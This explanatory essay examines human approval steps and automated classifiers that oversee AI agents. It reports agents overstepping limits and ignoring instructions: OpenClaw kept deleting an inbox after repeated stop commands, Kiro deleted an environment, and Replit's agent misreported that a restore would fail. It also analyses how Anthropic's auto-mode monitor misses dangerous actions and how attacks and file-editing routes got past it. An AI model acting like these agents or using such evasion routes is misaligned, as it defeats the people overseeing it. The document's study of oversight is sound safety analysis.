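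None of these fixes is an approval step. The agent had broken a rule about asking for permission, and Replit mainly reduced the damage it could do if it broke the rule again.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. For weeks she had used OpenClaw on a small test inbox, where it suggested what to delete and waited for her answer. In February 2026 she switched it to her real inbox, again asking for suggestions and adding "don't action until I tell you to".

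The real inbox was much larger. By Yue's account, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog with her screenshot, its size triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that compaction compresses earlier material when an agent's context window fills up, and some of the detail disappears. Yue's agent still had the task of sorting the inbox, but without the condition she had attached to it.

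The screenshot shows the agent running a command with the comment "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15". At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. Over the next three minutes she told the agent not to do that, then to stop and not do anything, and then typed "STOP OPENCLAW". It carried on, and another comment read "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She ran to the Mac mini computer that hosted the agent and shut down its processes there. (Commenters told her that OpenClaw recognises a plain "stop", which may be why her longer messages failed, but stopping an agent from a distance is a separate problem.)

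The size of the loss is uncertain. TechBriefly (2026) reports a loss of more than 200 emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent attempted to delete them. According to AIChief, the news site TechCrunch couldn't independently verify what happened. The cause is also uncertain. Yue told another user that she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and might have missed one.

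If she did miss one, the conclusion is the same, because her safeguard was then one instruction that conflicted with another. She could also have had OpenClaw's approval step as a safeguard. It covers "Exec" tool calls, which is how the screenshot labels the agent's commands, and a version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* (2026) from 20 January already describes it. Nobody seems to have reported whether Yue had it switched on. OpenClaw's later documentation says that commands run without approval unless the user tightens the settings. If that was already true in February and she had not changed the settings, her instruction was the only safeguard against the deletions.

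Even with approvals on, the agent might have deleted emails without asking. It searched the inbox with a command-line program for Gmail, and it probably used the same program to delete. A user who got tired of approving searches and allowed the whole program would have allowed the deletions too. OpenClaw lets users restrict a permission to particular arguments, so they could allow searches without allowing deletions, but they have to think of it beforehand.

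Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent afterwards apologised and said it had saved a permanent rule to show its plan and get explicit approval before acting. Tom's Hardware notes that the memory file survives compaction, so a rule saved there would not be lost that way, but it is still an instruction rather than an approval step.

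### Kiro and the engineer's permissions

In December 2025 an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service went down in one region. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the outage lasted 13 hours and that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make changes. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that such outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

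In a public reply, Amazon confirmed a disruption to AWS Cost Explorer, a tool that customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and said no customer had contacted it about this. It blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also said the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS was entirely false. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event took place elsewhere in Amazon.

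The disruption is therefore confirmed, but the 13-hour figure and the plan to delete the environment come only from the newspaper's unnamed sources. On Kiro's involvement, Amazon told the Financial Times that it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", as quoted in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*.

Amazon's explanation is plausible, and the problem it describes is common. AWS told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation before taking any action by default, but that the engineer was using a role (a set of permissions that a person or program takes on) with "broader permissions than expected". Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* adds that Kiro normally needs two people to sign off on its changes, but that it had its operator's permissions. An agent that inherits a person's permissions can do whatever she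 can, including things neither she nor her employer realised she could do.

People often have far more access than they use. This rarely causes trouble, because an engineer who can delete a live system generally knows not to do so to fix a fault. Employers rely on that judgement without writing it down. An agent that takes over the role gets the access without the judgement. If it then causes damage, "user error" and "AI error" can both be accurate descriptions.

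Inherited permissions also make the record unclear. If the agent acts under the engineer's name, a log may show only that she deleted the environment. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, has criticised companies for "accountability laundering", meaning blaming the algorithm when something goes wrong. Amazon blamed the person rather than the algorithm. Either claim would be easier to check if the agent had its own identity and there were a record of who approved each action.

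Amazon diagnosed a problem with permissions, and its remedies included a human check in the form of mandatory peer review for access to production systems. Replit, by contrast, changed what its agent could access after the agent ignored a human check.

### Would limits and backups work better?

These incidents can be read as evidence that an approval step is a poor substitute for withholding the dangerous permission. Narrow permissions work even when no one is awake or alert, and they cause no delay once someone has set them. They also avoid a serious weakness of approval steps, which depend on people reading what they approve. Yue wanted suggestions, so OpenClaw needed to read her mail but didn't need to delete any of it.

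Here is how each measure might have done, going by the published accounts:

| Measure | Replit | Yue | Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced approval | Stops the deletion if Lemkin refuses it | Stops the deletions if Yue refuses them | Unclear, since an engineer might have approved the plan |
| Narrow permissions | Stops it, if the agent can't change live data | Stops it, if the agent can only read mail | Stops it, on Amazon's account |
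| Separate environments | Stops it | Little help, because the fault appeared only in the real inbox | Unclear |
| Backup or restore | Lemkin recovered the data | Helps if the emails are still in the trash | Restores the service, but only after an outage |

Narrow permissions are the best option. If an agent can do its job without a permission, removing the permission is better than asking someone to supervise its use.

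The objection is weaker when the job needs the dangerous permission. The bookkeeping agent has to be able to pay suppliers. Its company can limit it to £5,000 a payment and to known suppliers, but a £4,200 invoice from a known supplier for goods that never arrived satisfies both limits. To reject it, someone has to know that the goods are missing. Permissions can also be wrong for months without anyone noticing, as the "broader than expected" role at Amazon shows. An approval request at least shows somebody the specific action before it happens.

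Permissions that look harmless separately can also be harmful together. Fortune (2026) quoted the example of an agent that can open a restaurant's reservation page and read a calendar full of personal information. The agent may need both permissions to book a table, but they don't settle whether it should put a particular calendar entry into the restaurant's form, because that depends on the entry.

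Separate environments work well for building things, because an agent can repeatedly delete a development database and waste only some of its user's time. But finished software has to move into production, and the decision to move it is a natural place for an approval step. Some actions also have no useful development version. For example, the company can send a test payment to a pretend bank, but that won't show whether the real invoice is genuine. Success in a test environment can also mislead people. Yue's test inbox worked for weeks because it was too small to trigger the fault, and she said afterwards that this had made her "overconfident".

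Backups reduce the loss from a mistake, and so reduce the value of asking for approval. Suppose an agent's deletions of company records are wrong once in 1,000 times, the reviewer catches half of the mistakes, and each review costs 50p. Without a backup, a wrong deletion loses £200,000, so each review saves £100 on average. With a good backup, the loss falls to £2,000, the cost of restoring the records and redoing the latest work, and each review saves £1 on average. Asking is still worthwhile, but it would not be if the reviewer caught fewer than a quarter of the mistakes.

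The same backup can't undo a payment, because restoring last night's copy of the company's accounts doesn't bring back the money. It can't recall a sent email or a leaked password either. A backup also has to be stored where the agent can't delete it along with the original, and someone has to be willing to try restoring it. The agent told Lemkin that a restore would fail, and he recovered his data only because he tried anyway.

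An approval step guards particular tools, but an agent may have another route to the same result, and only permissions can close that gap. If the bookkeeping agent can run commands on a computer that stores the bank password, it could write a short program that pays the supplier without calling the guarded payment tool. OpenClaw has a strict setting for a similar case, which requires approval for code typed directly into a command even if the user has allowed the programming language to run. Its documentation also warns that approvals don't make files read-only. Once a person approves a command, it can change whatever the underlying permissions allow.

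The two measures can be combined. The bank could issue the company one set of credentials that can only draft payments and another that can release them. The agent gets the first set, and the harness keeps the second where the agent can't read it. Each time the manager approves a payment, the harness uses the second set to release that payment alone. Even if the agent forgot all its instructions, it could only draft payments at the bank.

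## How well people review what AI agents propose

An approval step can hold a payment, but it doesn't ensure that the office manager reads the request. Most of the examples so far have used an invented figure for how many wrong payments she catches, which was half. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, funded a test of something similar in 2026, people caught about one in seven.

### One dangerous command per session

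Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic acknowledged in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that the repeated prompts led to approval fatigue. In August 2026 it made auto mode, an automated check, the default for new sessions on several plans, and it published an experiment to support the change.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study for which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded what the tester did. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

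Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). The testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also published how often the two disagreed, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

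| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught few of the dangerous commands that auto mode missed, which is where people who want both a human and an automated check usually hope the human will help. Auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped six of them, about 5 per cent. They stopped about 15 per cent of the dangerous commands that auto mode had blocked. Requiring both approvals would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

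These rates change the calculation for the bookkeeping agent. The $50,000 payment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and asking a manager to review it costs 50 cents. A manager who catches 13.6 per cent of wrong payments saves an average of $6.80 per review, and one who catches 5 per cent saves $2.50, so asking is still worthwhile. For a $1,500 payment with the same chance of error, the 13.6 per cent reviewer saves about 20 cents, so asking her loses money. Asking also loses money if she reviews the $50,000 payment after an automated check as good as auto mode and adds as little to it as the testers did, because she then saves about 28 cents.

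### How far the figure carries

A payment isn't a shell command, though, and there are good reasons to doubt that the manager would do as badly as the testers.

The testers gained nothing by reading every prompt carefully, because the code belonged to nobody they knew and a wiped test environment would not have harmed them. By the break-even rule, approving prompts without careful reading was close to sensible. Someone looking after her own company's database has much more reason to read them. She also knows what normally happens there, while a tester in an unfamiliar project has less to compare a strange command with. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than people are in everyday work.

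Some of the fall from 17 to 5 per cent may also come from differences between testers rather than from fatigue. Testers who approve everything instantly get through more prompts, so the group that reached 50 prompts may have contained more careless people to begin with. Placing the dangerous prompt at random wouldn't fully remove this problem, because only testers who kept going that long could see a late one.

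The published results also omit how often the testers, or auto mode, refused harmless commands during the experiment. Those figures matter because a reviewer who refused every command would have scored 100 per cent but been useless.

Anthropic had an interest in the study's result. It commissioned the study, sells the product and published the result when announcing a change that lets its agent run for longer without interruption. This doesn't make the counts wrong, and a slightly favourable choice of commands could not explain a gap of 75 percentage points. But this is only one study, and the 13.6 per cent figure may not hold for payments or medical records. Willison found the general point about confirmation fatigue easy to accept, but noted that auto mode still missed 11 per cent. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks that hide instructions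 in web pages and files.

Anthropic still recommends that users personally review Claude's actions when they make high-stakes changes to production systems. This advice can be reconciled with the experiment's main result if people are better at reviewing a few important changes to their own systems than strangers are at reviewing dozens of prompts. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

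### Prompts and plans

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users in ordinary use approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval.

The 97 per cent approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If one command in 1,000 should be refused, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of them, and users who refuse 3 per cent are refusing 30 times as many as they should. The controlled experiment is more informative because we can't tell good reviewers from inattentive ones by their approval rate unless somebody knows which commands should be refused.

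The 39 per cent figure isn't a catch rate either. People reject plans because they have changed their minds, prefer another method, or see that the agent has misunderstood them. Few of those plans would have caused harm. But the figure does suggest that people engage with plans. A plan normally arrives before the work starts, so rejecting it wastes little work. It also concerns what users want, which they know better than anyone. A permission prompt interrupts them, and they have to judge whether a particular command is safe, which they may not know.

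So it matters whether people review actions one at a time or together. The bookkeeping agent could ask the manager about each of 40 payments separately, or it could show her the whole month's payments on one page, with new suppliers and unusual amounts at the top. On that page she might notice that the roofer has billed for a roof he hasn't finished. She might also notice two payments to the same supplier, which she couldn't see from any single request.

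After a person approves a plan, the agent may do something else. Mitchell and colleagues report research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Deviation from the plan is mostly not a problem for a payment run, because the harness can execute exactly the list of accounts and amounts that the manager approved and hold anything extra. It is harder to prevent in programming, because a plan to "remove outdated test data" doesn't list the commands, and often nobody could list them until the agent has inspected the system. Approval of such a plan covers only the goal, so the harness still has to stop the agent before any high-stakes command.

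### Why attentive people miss things

Some of the failure is habituation. People learn to ignore a confirmation box that has appeared twenty times and never mattered. TianPan.co's *The Are-You-Sure Confirmation Step Your Users Learned to Click Through*, a blog post, calls this a successful adaptation rather than a lapse. It cites a 2015 brain-imaging study in which the visual cortex's response to a repeated security warning dropped sharply after the second viewing, and another study in which only 14 per cent of users noticed that the text of a confirmation box had changed. These are second-hand summaries, but the 14 per cent figure is close to Anthropic's result.

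Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare, also declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI systems affect doctors' diagnoses. A programmer who answers permission prompts in the middle of a project may well face all three at once.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions even when they are wrong, is more troubling, because it affects people who are looking carefully. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale with the help of what they took to be an AI system. Its suggestions were all correct in the first ten cases, but the experimenters included wrong ones among the other 40. Inside Precision Medicine reports that inexperienced radiologists chose the right grade almost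 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, and less than 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For radiologists who averaged more than 15 years of experience, the figures were 82 and 45.5 per cent.

These radiologists had trained for years to do exactly this task, and a wrong suggestion still misled most of them. But the experiment was only a small reading exercise, without patients waiting for results. Every case also came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how the radiologists would have done alone.

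In a later eye-tracking study, readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71 to 39 per cent when the AI system gave a false negative, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. In those cases, the readers' eyes also settled less often and for less time. They seem to have searched less because the system's result implied there was no cancer to find.

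Experience seems to partly protect reviewers from an AI system's mistakes. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers judged scans without an aneurysm to be unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when they worked alone, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI system had marked a false finding. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings under both conditions. The study had only nine readers, so it doesn't overturn the mammography result.

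Automation may also erode expertise. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued this about industrial plants and aircraft in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But the operator keeps her skill by doing the work that the machine now does. When it fails, she faces an unusually hard problem, out of practice and with little sense of what led up to it. A better machine makes this worse because she gets even less practice.

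After a few years of approving the agent's drafts, the office manager may no longer remember which suppliers normally bill for delivery. Sánchez cites some direct evidence of this kind of loss from colonoscopy. After doctors had routinely used AI assistance to find polyps, their detection rate without it fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. This was a before-and-after comparison, so another change in the meantime might explain the drop, and Sánchez treats it as a signal rather than a demonstrated effect.

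People and AI systems sometimes work well together. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 for the standard reading by two radiologists, and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. This probably worked because the radiologists still examined the images themselves, which is a different task from approving a proposal somebody else has prepared.

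Reviewers can also err in the opposite direction, by making too little use of good advice. In a trial of diagnostic reasoning described in the same review, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and doctors without it scored 74, although the model alone scored 92.

### Three critics

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them. Worse, he thought, the requirement gives officials an excuse to adopt a faulty algorithm, since a person will supposedly catch its mistakes. Green wanted agencies to have to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that their proposed oversight works before relying on it.

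The anthropologist M. C. Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when a complex system fails, the nearest human operator can end up taking the blame, even though she had little control over the system. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. An approval button is well suited to shifting blame this way. If a manager approves a forged invoice as her 200th request of the day, the log will show her name and the time, but not that the design made the mistake likely.

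Mitchell and colleagues agree with most of this diagnosis but still want human oversight, and they hold developers and the organisations that use agents responsible for making it work. They note that the user has conflicting roles, because she wants the job done but is also supposed to be the one who stops it. They also describe a feedback loop. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success and trains its model on them, approvals from tired users will reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make the next reviewer's job harder.

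They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions within a plan already under way. That seems right, though incomplete. Anthropic's experiment can't settle whether people will adapt, because it followed them through one session rather than a year of use.

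Green disagrees with Mitchell's group about what to do first, but a company could follow both. It could try to help its reviewers, but not count their approval as a safeguard until it has measured how much they catch.

### What Article 14 asks of the overseer

European law takes up automation bias by name. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must reach its user in a form that enables the people assigned to oversight, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

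- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it, so that it halts in a safe state

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. (Two independent reviewers who each caught 13.6 per cent of errors would catch about 25 per cent between them.)

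None of these duties apply yet. Those for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as systems used in hiring or credit assessment, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI systems built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Even then, the article probably won't cover the bookkeeping agent.

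With decent training and a readable interface, people could do much of what the article describes. The clause on automation bias is the weak one, because it requires only that people can remain *aware* of the bias, and awareness doesn't make it go away. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by a model's wrong advice.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act requires the provider, the company that makes the system, to enable awareness of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system. But the bias occurs at the deployer, the organisation that uses the system and sets the overseer's workload. They also doubt that anyone could enforce the clause, because a regulator could prove that an overseer relied too heavily on the system only by knowing the right decision, which is unknown in many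 cases. They suggest that the technical standards written under the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI systems.

Gardhouse and colleagues find the deployer's duties weak. The deployer must assign oversight to competent people with enough training and authority, but the Act doesn't clearly oblige it to carry out the oversight measures that the provider has specified. They also think the article assumes too readily that a person can follow what an agent is doing in real time and that someone can halt or reverse its actions.

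People may fail to press a stop button even when one is available. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026 and got caught in the steps. Riders walked past him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. The AI Act improves on that situation in one respect, because a named person would have the job of watching. But Perez observes that provisions like Article 14 rarely specify who may stop a system and when, and an overseer who is unsure of her authority may also hesitate.

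### What might make reviewers better

Cutting the number of prompts has the most direct support, from the decline within Anthropic's sessions. It also leaves more time for each decision. Suppose an agent generates 2,000 requests a month, one of them dangerous, and the manager spends thirty seconds on each. If the harness sends her only the riskiest 100, she can spend ten minutes on each without spending more time overall. One request in 100 is then dangerous instead of one in 2,000, provided the dangerous request is among those selected.

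Fewer prompts may not be enough, though. Even early in a session, the testers caught only about 17 per cent of dangerous commands, so a company that cuts its prompts from fifty to five and changes nothing else might do no better.

The reasons behind the 39 per cent rejection rate suggest that reviewing plans or batches should help. Mitchell and colleagues recommend having the agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes together. This suits drafts and code, which the reviewer can still undo, but not actions such as sending emails, which can't be undone by the time the reviewer sees them.

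Asking an agent to explain itself has a poor record of helping reviewers catch its mistakes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that showing physicians the model's reasoning didn't reduce the influence of its biased answers, although the estimates were extremely imprecise. If an agent proposes paying a forged invoice, a fluent explanation may make the reviewer more likely to approve it.

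Typed confirmation and enforced delays are meant to make people think before they click, but there is little evidence that they help people who supervise AI agents. Someone who types "CONFIRM" thirty times a day will soon do it without reading, and someone who has to wait ten seconds can look at her phone instead of the request. What people have to type probably matters more than having to type. If the manager has to enter the last four digits of the account number from the supplier's contract, she has to consult something other than the agent's request, and the digits won't match if the account number in the request has been changed.

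Mitchell and colleagues describe a stronger version in which the reviewer records her own view before seeing the agent's proposal. This guards against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Accounts departments already do something like it when they check an invoice against the purchase order and delivery note, which both exist before anyone proposes a payment. The method adds work, and Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce their over-reliance.

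Rotation and breaks have some indirect support. If tiredness causes much of the decline within a session, a fresh reviewer should do better than one on her sixtieth prompt. Rotation can also include regularly doing the underlying task without the agent, which addresses Bainbridge's worry about lost skill. For example, the manager could prepare one payment run in six by hand. A three-person company may have nobody to rotate with, but it should still separate roles to some extent, because the person who most needs the payment to go out today is a poor choice to approve it.

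Test cases are perhaps the most useful remedy, because a company can use them to check whether the others work. The company plants a known error among the real requests and records whether the reviewer catches it, much as airport scanners insert pictures of fake weapons into images of real bags. Without planted errors, a small company could hardly measure how often its reviewers catch mistakes. If the manager reviews 20 payments a month and one in 2,000 is wrong, she will see a real error about once every eight years.

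Two planted errors a month would give the company 24 results a year. If the manager caught 12, her true catch rate would probably be between 30 and 70 per cent, a wide range but enough to distinguish her rate from that of Anthropic's testers. The harness must block a planted payment even if she approves it, as the experimenters did with their dangerous commands. She should also know that the tests exist and what happens when she misses one. Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers can reuse the data to judge performance. A manager who fears for her job could protect her score by refusing anything slightly odd, so the company would also have to count the good payments she blocks.

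## Automated checks that approve actions in place of a person

A second AI model can answer an approval request in place of a person. This is appealing because paid testers caught only about one dangerous command in seven. Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code is the best-documented example.

### Which actions reach the check

Auto mode doesn't check every action. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness first applies any rules the user has set, which can allow a tool call, block it or require a person's approval. It then allows most read-only actions, along with edits to ordinary files in the project folder. Anthropic reasons that the user can review those edits later through version control, which records changes to the files. Nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier, a separate model that decides whether to block the action.

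A user's own rules could let commands bypass the classifier. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and Anthropic found that many of these rules were very broad. For example, a rule that allows any command starting with "python" lets the agent run almost any program. Auto mode suspends such rules while it is on, so the classifier still checks those commands.

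The classifier uses a list of actions to block. In March 2026 Anthropic described more than twenty default rules, covering actions such as destroying or leaking data, disabling logs, running code from untrusted sources and skipping the checks on shared systems. The list has since become longer and more specific, and now includes deleting files from a shared temporary folder by pattern instead of by name, because the pattern might match somebody else's files.

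The classifier also has instructions on what counts as permission. "Clean up my branches" does not authorise a batch of deletions, and "can we fix this?" is treated as a question rather than an order. According to the current documentation, a user who wants the agent to force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch, has to name the branch, so "you can force-push" isn't enough. This strictness is sensible when acting on a vague request could destroy somebody's work.

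### What the classifier doesn't see

In the March design, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations, because an agent trying to delete a branch may also claim, convincingly but falsely, that the branch is its own. It also removes the results of tool calls, because an attacker would plant instructions in web pages and files. A separate scan looks for such instructions in the results and adds a warning before the agent reads them.

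Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs. Adding the explanations and results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. When it was shown only the tool calls, it missed the fewest of these actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Withholding the results can prevent a classifier from detecting mistakes. Suppose the bookkeeping agent misreads an invoice for £4,200 and proposes to pay £42,000. A classifier built like auto mode's would receive "pay this month's suppliers" and a call to release £42,000, but not the invoice, so it couldn't detect the extra zero. The office manager could spot the error if she checked the invoice.

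The harness can supply some of the missing facts. Auto mode now checks whether a repository is public before an upload, and whether a folder contains unsaved work before a command that might discard it. A harness for payments could also look up the amount on the purchase order.

### Two stages, and how often they err

The classifier checks an action in up to two stages. The first stage is fast and answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the model processes the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage and skip the second.

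Anthropic published error rates for both stages in March 2026. The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the check blocks, and the false negative rate is the share of dangerous ones that it lets through.

| Test set | Error measured | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real "overeager" actions | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
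| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a password it happened to find. The 17 per cent, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", is the most relevant figure here, but it is based on 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 30 per cent. The cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. They exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

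In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes), the classifier treated this as consent to a force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

### Ten thousand actions

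To see what these rates mean together, suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 50 are dangerous.

| Arrangement | Dangerous actions that go ahead | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 50 | 0 |
| A person answers 10,000 prompts and catches 13.6% | About 43 | Unknown |
| Fast stage alone | About 3 | About 850 |
| Both stages | 8 or 9 | About 40 |

The figure of 50 is invented. The rates come from different datasets, so the comparison is only rough. The person's catch rate was measured on planted commands in a paid study, the classifier's miss rate on the 52 overeager actions, and its false-block rate on ordinary work at Anthropic.

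With both stages, the check blocks about 80 actions, and half of them are harmless. Programmers can tolerate this because the harness gives the agent the reason for each block, and the agent usually finds another way. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and a person gets the prompts again. In March, a session with nobody present would end at that point. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working, which is a weaker safeguard.

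The reasoning stage avoids about 800 false blocks but lets through about five more dangerous actions, or one for every 155 false blocks avoided. If a false block costs 50 cents of somebody's time, using the reasoning stage is worthwhile only when a dangerous action costs less than about $78 on average. For $50,000 payments, a company should prefer the more cautious stage and accept the extra blocks.

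### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied sessions from actual use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Anthropic reports serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions.

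This is better evidence than a test with a planted command in one respect, because the users were working on their own projects. But they also chose their own mode, and people who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions three times as often as manual sessions, auto mode would have had more serious harm per session. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it can't establish that.

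### Tests that Anthropic paid for

Anthropic brought in two outside organisations. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes Apollo's work as a pilot, meant partly to develop a method for attacking this kind of monitor. Anthropic reports that the classifier missed 12 per cent of Apollo's synthetic attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7 per cent afterwards. Some of the improvement was on attacks Anthropic had never seen, so the changes did more than patch known cases.

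Trajectory Labs tested whether hidden instructions could hijack the agent. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This gives only limited support for the check, because Anthropic's latest models resisted almost every attack without it, with an average attack success rate of 0.09 per cent. The result also does not show that auto mode stops all attacks. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that another researcher later got past it in three of five runs in one set and four of five in another, though these samples are too small to give a general rate.

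### Independent tests

Researchers without a contract have found larger gaps, mostly by choosing harder cases.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests for maintaining software systems in which the user's aim was clear but the target, reach or risk was not. The requests led to 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81 per cent of those that went beyond what the user had authorised, partly because 36.8 per cent of the 253 were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. Agents that couldn't find the usual delete command often got the same result by editing the file that recorded the system's state. Of the actions it did examine, the classifier missed 70.3 per cent of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9 per cent of the harmless ones.

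Ji and colleagues say that their result reflects a different workload and doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 per cent. That is fair, and Anthropic has changed auto mode since they tested it. Still, people do write vague requests. At an 81 per cent miss rate, about 40 of the 50 dangerous actions in the example would go ahead, nearly as many as with the paid testers. (People might also do worse than usual on requests like these.)

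A second test is closer to the bookkeeping agent's work. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used tasks such as reading a landlord's letter and changing the standing order for the rent to 1,200. It then gave each check tool calls that the task didn't need, such as redirecting another standing order to a stranger, and measured the share the check would allow, weighted by harm. Auto mode scored 0.30, four research systems scored between about 0.08 and 0.13, and a crude check based only on the tool's name scored 0.36.

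Auto mode was much less likely to make the opposite error of refusing legitimate calls. It refused only 4 to 8 of 316, while the research systems refused between 17 and 127. It also handled the rent itself correctly, allowing the right amount and blocking two wrong ones. Sharma and colleagues could score auto mode only on calls that its agent was willing to make. Anthropic also designed it for programming, so it may be less suited to managing a bank account. But a company considering it for that purpose should know that it tends to err towards allowing calls.

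A third problem is that checks that read only a command's text can miss its effects. Programmers use "make clean" to remove files that they can easily rebuild, but a separate file in the project determines what the command deletes, which could include the source code. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, records what changed, and has a model judge the effects. If the model objects, Caper restores the earlier state.

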